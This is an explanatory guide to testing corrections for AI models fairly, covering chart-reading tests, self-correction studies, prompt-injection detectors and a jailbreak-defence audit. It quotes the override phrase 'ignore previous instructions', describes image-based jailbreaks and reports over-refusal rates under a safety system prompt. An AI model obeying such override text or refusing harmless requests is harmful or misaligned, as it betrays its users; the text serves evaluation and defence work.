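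The source of the benign charts matters less when testing a correction than when testing a detector. The evaluator runs the same benign chart with and without the correction, so the difference is a fair measure of harm on that chart, whatever its source. The source matters more when the evaluator compares the change on benign charts with the change on misleading ones. If the benign charts are also easier, a correction that improves chart reading in general has little room to improve results on them, and its larger gain on the misleading charts will look like protection against deception. Pairing each misleading chart with a benign twin that has the same data and question rules out that explanation.

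Benign twins cover only some of the inputs a system will receive, because each is paired with a distorted version. VisDeception's benign charts come with questions about differences, trends and other impressions that a distortion might affect, but users will also ask which year a chart starts in, or ask about a treemap. A correction that can't handle treemaps would show no loss on these twins. A sample of ordinary inputs from the system's users is better for measuring everyday harm, while twins are better for separating the effects of the distortion and the correction. A thorough test would include both and report them separately.

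### Benign items that look misleading

Even a large sample of ordinary inputs can be too easy to reveal harm. A correction that makes a model more likely to treat unusual axes as misleading won't much affect how it reads a plain bar chart that starts at zero. It is more likely to cause errors on a chart of league rankings with first place at the top, a fever chart that begins at 35 °C, or a chart that shows the same temperatures in Celsius on one axis and Fahrenheit on the other. All three are benign, but each looks like a known distortion. If such charts are rare in the benign set, errors on them will barely change the average score.

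Research on refusals is a good example, where the inputs to catch are dangerous requests and the harm is refusing harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

One of their experiments tested an inference-time change by giving Mistral-7B, a small open model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that emphasised safety. Full refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, while full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. The harm varied widely by question type. With the system prompt, the model fully refused 28% of the questions set in a safe context, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, up from none. It still answered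 every question about definitions and historical events, so a benign set containing only those types would have shown no harm.

Röttger and colleagues attribute false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. They caution that some of their prompt types are contrived and unlikely to come up in normal use. The 9.6% therefore does not estimate how often users would be refused.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, applied the same idea to gates that detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" in a model's input. To build their test set, NotInject, they ranked words by how often they appear in attacks and, separately, in ordinary text, and kept those that rank much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. The language model then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining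 trigger words, and Li and Liu checked these, partly by hand, for accidental attacks. NotInject contains 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

The table gives the percentage of each kind of text that five detectors classified correctly.

| Detector | Ordinary benign text | NotInject | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.82 | 0.88 | 97.10 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.20 | 56.64 | 48.60 |
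| LakeraGuard | 90.89 | 87.61 | 53.19 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 95.18 | 99.71 | 28.28 |
| InjecGuard | 85.74 | 87.32 | 77.39 |

ProtectAIv2 is the clearest example of harm that easy test items can hide. It wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary benign text, which some users might tolerate, but 43% of the benign sentences with trigger words. PromptGuard flagged so much that its false positives were obvious even on ordinary text. LlamaGuard3 did very well on both benign sets but missed most of the attacks. NotInject contains only benign sentences, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on it.

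InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, and its NotInject score should be treated with some caution. They avoided training it on NotInject, but they did train it on 1,000 harmless sentences that the same language model had written around one, two or three suspicious words, which is very close to how NotInject was made. Without that training stage, the detector scored 64.31% on NotInject. Some of the improvement may come from training on this style of sentence, and a tuning set can leak into a test in the same way even when the two share no items.

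Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the detector Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.54%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Evaluators can't use a test set to compare detectors that make no mistakes on it, so they will have to look for new kinds of misleading resemblance as the old ones stop causing errors.

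### Choosing items by the baseline's results

Testing a correction on questions the model gets wrong can show a large gain even if the correction does nothing, although those are the questions that need correcting.

A model that has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly will get about 100 wrong on the first run. If those failures become the test set, the baseline's recorded score on them is 0%. When the model answers the same questions again with nothing changed, it will get about 50 right. A correction that does nothing would therefore appear to raise accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

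The opposite error can occur with benign items. Suppose an evaluator keeps only the 100 questions that the model got right, to see whether the correction makes it get them wrong. The recorded baseline is then 100%. Asking the same questions again yields about 50 right answers, an apparent loss of 50 points. On the full 200 questions, the two errors cancel, and the model still gets about 100 right.

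The size of the error depends on how much the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose it answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly 90% of the time and the other 100 correctly 10% of the time. The first run produces about 100 failures, 10 on the easier questions and 90 on the harder ones. When the model retries those failures, it gets about 9 from each group right, for an apparent gain of 18 points. Keeping only the first run's successes would give an apparent loss of 18 points.

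Evaluators often set the temperature, which controls randomness in decoding, to zero so that a model will repeat its answers, but Röttger and colleagues still got slightly different answers from GPT-4 to the same prompts. They also found that tiny changes to a prompt could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. Most corrections change the prompt, so they will flip some answers whether or not their content is useful. If the test set contains only recorded failures, any flip to the right answer counts as a gain and no flip can count as a loss.

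It is safest to choose items by how they were built and keep them regardless of how the baseline performs on them. An evaluator who needs hard items can screen them with a different model, then run the baseline on those that remain. Gardner and colleagues advise against having any model in the loop while people write the items, because the set will then lean towards that model's particular failures. They allow a few trial items to find out which features are worth the effort.

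### Answer keys that reward damage

The answer key can also make a correction seem to help when it doesn't. As the chart study found, a correction that loses data can score well when the right answer is "not enough information".

Suppose the right answer to 40 of 100 misleading items is "not enough information", and the baseline gets 30 items right: 6 of those 40 and 24 of the other 60. A correction then deletes the necessary values from a random half of the items in each group, and the model answers "not enough information" to every item with deleted values. Of the 40, it now gets 23 right: the 20 with deletions and 3 of the remaining 20, the same rate as before. Of the 60, it gets only 12 right. The total rises from 30 to 35, although the correction only deleted data.

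Scoring the two groups separately shows the harm. Accuracy on the 40 items rises from 15% to 57.5%, while accuracy on the other 60 falls from 40% to 20%. The benign set should also contain some unanswerable questions, in about the same proportion as the misleading set. Otherwise "not enough information" is a good guess on the misleading set but always wrong on the benign one.

HallusionBench handles uncertainty more carefully than most tests. Guan and colleagues accept "uncertain" as right only when the model receives no image, because they are testing for hallucination, not general knowledge. Even under this rule, a model that answered "uncertain" to every question would get 178 of 1,129 right, or 15.8%.

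A scoring key can fail to penalize worse answers, or even reward them. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer a safe prompt as full compliance, no matter how inaccurate the answer is. That is reasonable in a test of refusals, but it means a system prompt could make every answer worse without changing the benign score.

### Questions the model can answer from memory

If a model can answer a question correctly without the input, a correction that makes it ignore the input will look effective. Guan and colleagues separate questions that make no sense without an image, such as whether two circles are the same size, from questions a well-informed reader could answer without one, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. They ask many of the second kind without an image to find out how the model answers from its training alone.

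Evaluators can add this check by running each question without its chart or passage and flagging those the model gets right. One run isn't enough for multiple-choice questions, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. With three runs, each with the options in a different order, the chance of guessing right every time falls to about 1.6%. It's better to report the flagged items separately than to delete them, because users also ask about things the model already knows.

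A model that remembers the data can answer without reading the chart. Invented data, such as CALVI's "country Z", avoid this problem. VisDeception uses real data and real names, and ChartQA is public, so some models may have seen the figures in training. Memory helps equally with both twins, so it can't create a false difference between them, but it can hide a real one. It can also make a correction that discards the chart look better than it is. One remedy is to change the values in the source table enough to change the right option before drawing either twin. The remembered answer is then wrong for both charts, so the model has to read them to answer correctly.

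## Choosing what to compare the correction with

A correction can score higher than the baseline even if it doesn't work the way its makers claim. The higher score may come from chance, extra computation, a clearer instruction or a hint from the answer key, and ruling these out takes further comparisons. Self-correction, in which a model reviews its first answer and may replace it, is the best example because researchers have run into most of these problems with it.

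### Self-correction with and without the answer key

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of those experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. Like the earlier papers, they first used the correct label to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, and then they ran it without the labels.

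The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options. GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 questions from each set.

| | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9 | 95.5 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Two rounds, stopping when right | 84.3 | 97.5 | 89.7 | 85.5 |
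| Two random guesses, stopping when right | – | – | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| One round, no labels | 75.1 | 91.5 | 38.1 | 79.5 |
| Two rounds, no labels | 74.7 | 89.0 | 41.8 | 80.0 |

When labels determine which answers the model reviews, it reviews only wrong ones, so accuracy can't fall. A rise is therefore weak evidence that the correction works, since random guessing also raises accuracy, and GPT-4's self-correction did worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong at first. Guessing among the four remaining options fixes a quarter of those on average, and a second guess fixes a third of the rest, which brings accuracy to 87.9%. Four rounds of guessing would bring it to 100%.

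Without labels, accuracy fell on both datasets for both models. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues attribute the sharp drop on CommonSenseQA to its wrong options, which often look relevant, so a prompt that asks the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option.

### Rerunning the baseline

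The baseline and the correction should run on the same items, with the same model version, temperature, token limit and program for extracting answers. Taking the baseline's score from an earlier paper is risky. Huang and colleagues noticed that one version of GPT-3.5 almost always judged its first answer correct, so they used a later version. If they had run the baseline on one version and the correction on the other, the difference in scores would have included the effect of the upgrade.

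The answer-reading program can distort the comparison even when it is the same for both. Most programs mark an answer wrong if they can't find it in the model's text, so a second pass can raise the score just by giving the model another chance to state its answer clearly. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits the change in accuracy into a part from items with two readable answers and a part from answers that became readable or unreadable. In the 12 combinations of model and task with many unreadable answers, the second part was generally larger. Self-correction appeared harmful with prompts that tended to cut the revised answer short, but helpful on the same models and tasks after the prompts were repaired.

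They then forced a readable answer from the reasoning that the models had already written. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of self-correction and its effect on items with two readable answers. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by forcing the same answer format with and without the correction, and by reporting how many answers were unreadable in each case.

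Running the baseline twice shows how many answers change through sampling alone. If a model gets an item right with probability p, the probability that exactly one of two independent runs gets it right is 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9, that is 18%. On 200 such items, about 18 right answers will turn wrong and about 18 wrong answers will turn right, while accuracy stays near 90%. An evaluator who skips this rerun might credit a correction with 18 repairs that sampling alone would have produced.

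Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation, but changing the prompt can still flip answers, regardless of what the change says. Measuring that effect requires a placebo.

### Placebos

A placebo has the same form as the correction but lacks its active content. For a warning about an inverted axis, the placebo could be a true but unhelpful sentence of the same length, such as one saying that the chart shows yearly data. For self-correction, it could be a second prompt to restate the answer neatly instead of looking for mistakes. For chart redrawing, it could be a chart redrawn from the same extracted data with the distortion put back in. If accuracy rises as much with the placebo as with the correction, the active content did not cause the gain.

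In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to test defences against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain text but comply when an image comes with it. The defences subtract a direction from the model's activations at one layer. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input, and a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. The researchers tested five models at three layers each, for 15 combinations in total.

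Two of the audit's conditions, T and W, include no defence and serve as reference points. Under T (text only), the model receives the request without the image. Under W (with image), it receives both, so W is the baseline. In the main experiment, the refusal rate under T is 100% because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused as plain text, so this rate marks full recovery and isn't a finding. On ordinary picture questions, T shows how well a model does without the picture, and the loss from a defence is the accuracy under W minus the accuracy with the defence.

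The placebo subtracts a random direction of the same magnitude. At its middle layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 harmful requests under W. Subtracting the average shift that an image causes raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 15.9%. The image-shift direction's advantage over the random one was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after adjusting for the 15 comparisons.

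The next table gives averages over the 15 combinations, in percentage points relative to W. The figures come from a separate run.

| What the defence subtracts or adds | Rise in refusals | Loss on ordinary picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the average shift that an image causes | 21.9 | 0.1 |
| Subtracts a direction learned from refused and accepted text requests | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Subtracts the difference between the shifts from jailbreak and benign images | 25.9 | 0.6 |
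| Adds an instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 |
| Subtracts a random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 |

The three proposed directions increased refusals but the random one didn't, so disturbing the model is not enough to make it refuse. On ordinary questions, the random direction did about as much damage as the proposed ones. The test had only 98 questions per combination, and Yin and colleagues regard differences below about 2 points as noise, so small losses may have gone undetected.

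In the utility results, the first two directions in the table have identical accuracies in all 15 combinations and in a second test with 190 English questions, although their refusal rates differ. It is worth checking whether both runs may have used the same direction by mistake.

The audit also shows why defences should be compared within one run. The image-shift defence on LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle layer scored 61.9% in the experiment above, 34.9% in the run behind the table, and 32.5% in a test of different strengths on 40 requests. The sets of requests differed. Comparing one defence's score from the first run with another's from the second could make two equally good defences appear 27 points apart.

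A random direction is also a fairly easy placebo to beat, since it may disturb parts of the activations that the model hardly uses. A direction from an unrelated contrast, such as indoor versus outdoor pictures, would be a harder test.

### Equal computation

One round of self-correction takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, while the first answer takes one. A fair baseline uses as many calls as self-correction does. The usual choice is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is selected.

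Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with voting over the same number of answers, and found that debate did worse. Debate's advantage over a single answer could therefore come from having several answers to choose from, and the criticism may have added nothing.

Voting needs to be tested on both benign and misleading items because it can affect them in opposite ways. Suppose every question has two options, and the model answers each misleading item correctly 30% of the time and each benign item 80% of the time. If the model answers each question five times independently, a majority vote gives the accuracies in the middle row of this invented example.

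| | Misleading | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 30% | 80% |
| Majority of five answers | 16% | 94% |
| Correction that uses five calls | 45% | 85% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, which is usually the wrong one on misleading items. The correction improves both scores compared with a single answer, but compared with voting it scores 29 points higher on misleading items and 9 points lower on benign ones. If most inputs in practice are benign, using the same five calls for voting could be better. The effect of voting is usually smaller on real test sets, because some items are much harder than others.

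*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines the two ideas by having the model criticise and revise several sampled answers before a majority vote. A fair comparison would be a majority vote over as many unrevised answers as can be generated with the same computation. Counting tokens measures that computation better than counting calls, because a call that includes an earlier answer and a critique uses more computation than one that includes only the question.

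### Testing each component alone

When a correction has several parts, the evaluator should also test each part on its own. For table-based answering in the chart study, this would include having the original model answer from the table.

Sometimes a correction seems to help mainly because of a single sentence in it. In one task from an earlier paper, the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly state that all of them had to appear, but the model had to identify missing ones in the review step, and self-correction seemed to help. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the model's answers covered more concepts without self-correction than the earlier paper's answers did with it. Adding self-correction then lowered the score.

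Because a gate is another component, the evaluator should compare a gated correction with both the baseline and the same correction applied to every input. Zhang (2026) made these comparisons for self-correction in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, using gates that trigger revision based on the first answer. The table gives three of the results, including those on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about causal inference).

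| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Compared with the baseline alone, the gate for Llama-3.1-8B appears to add 26 points, but revising everything adds nearly as much. The gate for Qwen2.5-7B is more useful, because revising everything does harm. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate misses a gain of almost 28 points from revising everything. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, because the surviving records can't confirm that every gate was set up without using the evaluation items.

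### Newer results on self-correction

Huang and colleagues found that self-correction generally failed in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that result no longer holds across models and tasks. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also found gains, most consistently on tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reported that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

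Some of the large gains may come from a second pass repairing unreadable or unfinished answers, without any better reasoning. In Zhang's test, Llama-3.1-8B's first answers on GSM8K were right only 17.4% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023. Unreadable or unfinished answers could partly explain Llama's low score.

The wording of the revision instruction also affects accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang held the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and tried five instructions for revising them. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. With stronger encouragement to switch answers, the number of right answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

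Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. The test places the same error once in the user's message and once in the model's own earlier output. The blind spot is the share of correction ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own output. A model that reaches the right answer for 80% of errors in the user's message, but only 20% of the same errors in its own output, has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't specially trained for long reasoning. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

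Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the maths problems with inserted errors, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. "But" and "However" also helped, though they too suggest a mistake, so they are not placebos for "Wait". A neutral continuation such as "Also" would be closer to a placebo.

Tsui did use a placebo when changing activations. A direction based on the difference between user errors and model errors raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on those maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. The placebo, a random direction of equal size, left it at 1.9%.

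These results don't show that "Wait" is safe to use on every answer, because all three main datasets contain only wrong answers. An evaluator would also need to add it to right answers and count how many the model abandons. The inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%.

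### Knowledge that must stay out of the correction

A correction may use only the information it would have in deployment, which excludes the right answer. The right answer can leak into a test in less obvious ways than it did in the early self-correction papers. If a system produces three revised answers and the evaluator counts the item as right when any of them is right, the evaluator is using the answer key to choose among them.

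The correction also must not use the kind of deception as an input, unless it includes a detector that identifies it. A run that supplies the true kind, as the chart study's warning did, is still worth doing if it is clearly labeled. If true warnings barely help, a better detector won't make the method work.

The information an evaluation most easily leaks is whether an item is misleading. Suppose a correction raises the score by 20 points on misleading items and lowers it by 6 on benign ones. An evaluator who switches it off for the benign half would report a gain of 20 points and no loss, but achieving that in practice requires a detector that classifies every item correctly. A real detector might flag 80% of misleading items and 10% of benign ones. If the flagged items respond to the correction like the rest, the gain falls to 16 points and the loss is 0.6.

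This can happen by accident. A researcher may write separate prompts for the two halves of the test, or a file name such as "inverted-axis-12" may end up in the prompt. It's safer to mix all the items, give them meaningless names, and run them through one program that has no access to the labels. A separate program can then add the labels for scoring.

### Settling prompts and thresholds in advance

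The evaluator should settle every prompt and threshold on the tuning items before running any test items. Otherwise, luck alone can add several points to the measured gain. Suppose ten warnings have no effect, and chance makes their measured changes vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten will then show a gain of about 4.6 points on average.

Wording can also have large real effects. In the audit by Yin and colleagues, a plain instruction to ignore the image left Pixtral-12B's refusal rate at 26.2% on one set of requests, and an emphatic version raised it to 78.5%. Trying both versions on tuning items is fine if the baseline's prompt is tuned with the same effort. Huang and colleagues point out that searching for a better review prompt uses human feedback or labelled examples, and that the same search could improve the first prompt without adding any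 model calls.

The main choice for a gate is its threshold. The newest version of Zhang's program selects it by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the gate on part of the training data and checks it on the rest. The program then applies that threshold unchanged to separate evaluation items. It reports any items that appear in both the training and evaluation data, but the evaluator has to remove them.

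The plan should also include rules for excluding results. Chen and colleagues added a rule about unreadable answers after seeing failures in their first round of results, and they acknowledge that this limits every analysis based on the remaining combinations. For most tests, a dated file with the exact prompts, model version, temperature, token limit, number of calls, threshold and treatment of unreadable answers is enough. If a fault requires a change after the test starts, the evaluator should rerun the baseline and every rival under the new settings and also report the earlier results.

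## Counting the answers a correction fixes and breaks

For each item, the baseline and the corrected system are both right, both wrong, or only one of them is right. An item is fixed if only the corrected system gets it right, and broken if only the baseline does. F and B are the numbers of fixed and broken items.

Suppose accuracy on 100 misleading items rises from 30% to 50%, while accuracy on 100 benign items falls from 90% to 84%. Many counts of fixed and broken answers would produce those figures, and the table shows one possibility.

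| Items | Baseline answer | Right with the correction | Wrong with the correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Right | 24 | 6 (broken) | 30 |
| Misleading | Wrong | 26 (fixed) | 44 | 70 |
| Benign | Right | 82 | 8 (broken) | 90 |
| Benign | Wrong | 2 (fixed) | 8 | 10 |

The fix rate is F divided by the number of answers the baseline got wrong, and the break rate is B divided by the number it got right. On the misleading items, the fix rate is 26/70, or 37%, and the break rate is 6/30, or 20%. On the benign items, the fix rate is 20% and the break rate is 9%. The net change, (F − B)/n, is +20 points on the misleading items and −6 points on the benign ones.

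If a is the baseline's accuracy, these measures are related as follows:

net change = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate

The net change therefore depends heavily on the baseline's accuracy. In the table, the correction breaks a smaller share of right answers on benign items than on misleading ones, but it breaks more right answers in total on the benign set, which has three times as many.

A correction can raise accuracy on one set and lower it on another even if its fix and break rates are the same on both. Suppose it fixes 40% of wrong answers and breaks 20% of right ones. Accuracy rises by 22 points on a misleading set with a 30% baseline and falls by 14 points on a benign set with a 90% baseline. The change is zero when the baseline is 40/(40 + 20), or about 67%. The opposite changes here come entirely from the different baselines, so they don't show that the correction has a special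 effect on misleading inputs. Table-based answering in the chart study may work partly like this, since the same second model answers every question.

### Turnover behind a small net change

The net change in correct answers doesn't show how many answers a correction fixed or broke. In the chart study, Qwen2VL-7B answered 60 of the 124 benign questions correctly without a correction and 51 with table-based answering. The correction could have broken 9 answers and fixed none, or broken all 60 and fixed 51 others. On the misleading charts, where the number of correct answers rose from 32 to 60, it could have fixed anywhere from 28 to 60. The extremes are unlikely, but the accuracies alone can't rule them out.

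The difference determines how much a gate could help. If the correction broke 9 benign answers and fixed none, the best possible gate would never apply it to benign charts, which would bring the total back to 60 right answers. If it broke 60 and fixed 51, a perfect gate could choose the better answer each time and get 111 right. High turnover also matters to users, who may get wrong answers to questions the system used to answer well, even though its average has barely changed.

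Some answers change only because of sampling noise, so the counts from a second run of the baseline belong beside those of the correction. The benign items that the correction broke are then worth reading one by one. There are often few enough to read in an afternoon, and they may share an obvious cause, such as a chart type that the table extractor can't handle.

### Refusals and "cannot tell"

A model that replies "cannot tell" to an answerable question has failed to help, but it hasn't misled anyone. If the evaluator marks that reply wrong, a correction that replaces wrong answers with "cannot tell" appears to do nothing. If the evaluator drops those items from the score, the correction can look better than it is. Counting "cannot tell" as a third outcome, separate from right and wrong answers, avoids both problems.

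In the next invented example, every question has an answer, and the baseline always gives one.

| Items | Baseline answer | Right with the correction | Wrong with the correction | "Cannot tell" with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Right (30) | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Misleading | Wrong (70) | 6 | 28 | 36 |
| Benign | Right (90) | 77 | 1 | 12 |
| Benign | Wrong (10) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

On the misleading items, the number of right answers stays at 30, so ordinary accuracy doesn't change. But wrong answers fall from 70 to 30, which could be valuable if people act on the answers. On the benign items, right answers fall from 90 to 78, and nearly all of the lost answers become "cannot tell".

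Accuracy on the questions the model answered rises on both sets, from 30% to 50% and from 90% to 94%. Those figures alone would make the correction look harmless, but it withholds 12 benign answers that the baseline got right. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of items answered, and count items that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from right to "cannot tell". When "not enough information" is the correct option, choosing it counts as a right answer.

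### Measuring the gap between twins

Matched twins allow another measure, the difference between a model's performance on the benign chart and on its misleading version. Mahbub and colleagues built theirs, the Deception Score, for the chart pairs in VisDeception. Each question there has seven ordered options, so an answer can be wrong by one option or by several. For pair i, let Gᵢ be the number of the correct option, Oᵢ the model's choice on the benign chart and Mᵢ its choice on the misleading one. The error on each chart is the distance from the correct option, and the score averages the difference over N pairs:

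Deception Score = (1/N) × Σ ( |Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ| )

If the correct option is 3 and the model chooses 4 on the benign chart and 6 on the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, and the pair contributes 2. A positive score means the distortion added error, while a negative score means the model was closer to the truth on the misleading charts.

The subtraction removes mistakes unrelated to the distortion, because a model that misreads both twins equally has a difference of zero. Measuring both errors from the correct option, rather than comparing the two answers directly, also avoids counting a change that leaves the model equally wrong. If the correct option is 3 and the model moves from 2 to 4, its answer shifts by two options but its error is 1 both times.

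These properties make the score useful for comparing distortions but risky for judging corrections. The average of the differences equals the average error on misleading charts minus the average error on benign ones, so the score falls if the error on misleading charts shrinks, but also if the error on benign charts grows.

| | Error on benign charts | Error on misleading charts | Deception Score |
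|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correction A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correction B | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Correction C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Corrections A and B both halve the score. A reduces the error on misleading charts. B makes the model worse at reading both kinds of chart, and the score improves only because performance drops more on the benign ones. C makes the model better at reading both kinds, but its score does not improve. A system that chose option 4 for every chart would score zero, which is the best possible score.

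The gap in accuracy between benign and misleading items has the same flaw. If a correction lowers accuracy on benign items from 90% to 84% and raises it on misleading items from 30% to 50%, the gap shrinks by 26 points, from 60 to 34, but 6 of those points come from the damage to benign items.

### The Deception Score results

Mahbub and colleagues used the score to test a two-step correction. The first call to the model turns the chart into a structured description that lists its data values, the type of marks, and the range and direction of each axis, with an optional field for warnings about anything unusual. The second call answers the question from the original chart and the description. Neither prompt includes a warning that the chart may be misleading, although the optional field is a slight hint.

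The correction lowered the score for eight of the ten models and raised it for the other two.

| Model | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Gemma3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.561 | 0.339 |
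| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

The paper highlights Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell by 76%, though the absolute change was small. Over 800 pairs, the distortions added about 79 option steps of error without the correction and about 19 with it. GPT-4o's score fell by a smaller percentage, but its absolute drop was more than three times as large.

The averages also don't show the large differences between distortions. Inverted axes, which account for about half of GPT-4o's score, remained a serious problem for it even though its score on them improved from 1.97 to 1.35. Qwen3-VL 32B improved from 2.11 to 0.95 on inverted axes, but worsened from 0.15 to 0.30 on truncated axes and from 0.51 to 0.65 on charts whose bubbles are out of proportion to their values.

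It is unclear whether the correction makes the models read benign charts worse. Mahbub and colleagues say that they report the score together with the error on each kind of chart, which would answer this, but their results tables contain only the difference. Some improvements took the score below zero, to −0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.02 for Qwen3-VL 32B on colour scales, and to −0.14 for Qwen3-VL 32B on dual axes. Negative scores this small may be noise, or the extra step may have introduced errors on the benign versions.

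The results without the correction give another reason for caution. The smallest Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, scores 0.251, while its three larger relatives score between 0.561 and 0.638. The smallest model's score is probably low because it misreads so many benign charts that a distortion has fewer correct answers to break, rather than because it is the best protected. On truncated and dual axes it scores exactly zero, as would a model that chose the same option for both twins every time.

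The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 misleading charts to see why the correction failed for Flash. Sometimes the description correctly noted the distortion, but the second call still gave an answer based on the picture. In other cases the description was wrong. For one truncated chart, the description included the truncation but gave an incorrect value for Russia. The same kind of mistake could also occur on the benign twin, and if it occurred on both, it would cancel out of the score.

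For most of the models, there is fairly good evidence that this correction reduces the effect of distortions, but that evidence doesn't show that they answer more questions correctly. Four columns giving the two average errors, each with and without the correction, would let readers check both.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

A model can make fewer errors on misleading items because it has become better at identifying them, or because it now judges more items misleading whether or not they are. Suppose a model reads news items and flags the ones it judges false. At first it flags 60% of the false items and 20% of the true ones. With a warning added to the prompt, it flags 80% of the false items and 40% of the true ones.

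The warning raises accuracy by 20 points on the false items but lowers it by 20 points on the true items, so a test on the false items alone would miss the loss. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item, is 70% both with and without the warning.

Signal detection theory gives a way to describe what changed. It assumes that each item provides some amount of evidence that it is false, that false items provide more on average, and that the model flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. If the evidence for each kind of item follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width, then the distance between their centres measures how well the model can tell them apart. This distance, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"):

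d′ = z(share of false items flagged) − z(share of true items flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the warning, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.10. Afterwards it is the same, at 0.84 − (−0.25). The model is no better at telling true from false, but its threshold has dropped by about 0.6 standard deviations.

Balanced accuracy stayed the same in this example, but a change of threshold can alter it too. Suppose the model initially flags only 17% of false items and 2% of true ones. Its d′ is again about 1.10, but its balanced accuracy is only 57.5%. If a warning lowers the threshold until the model flags 60% of false items and 20% of true ones, balanced accuracy rises to 70% with no improvement in discrimination. Reporting accuracy on both kinds of item is therefore necessary, but a higher average doesn't prove that the model has become better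 at telling them apart.

When a model gives a probability or a rating instead of a verdict, the evaluator can calculate the two shares at every threshold and plot one against the other. The area under that curve is the probability that a randomly chosen false item receives a higher rating for falsity than a randomly chosen true one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and calculating it doesn't require the bell-curve assumption.

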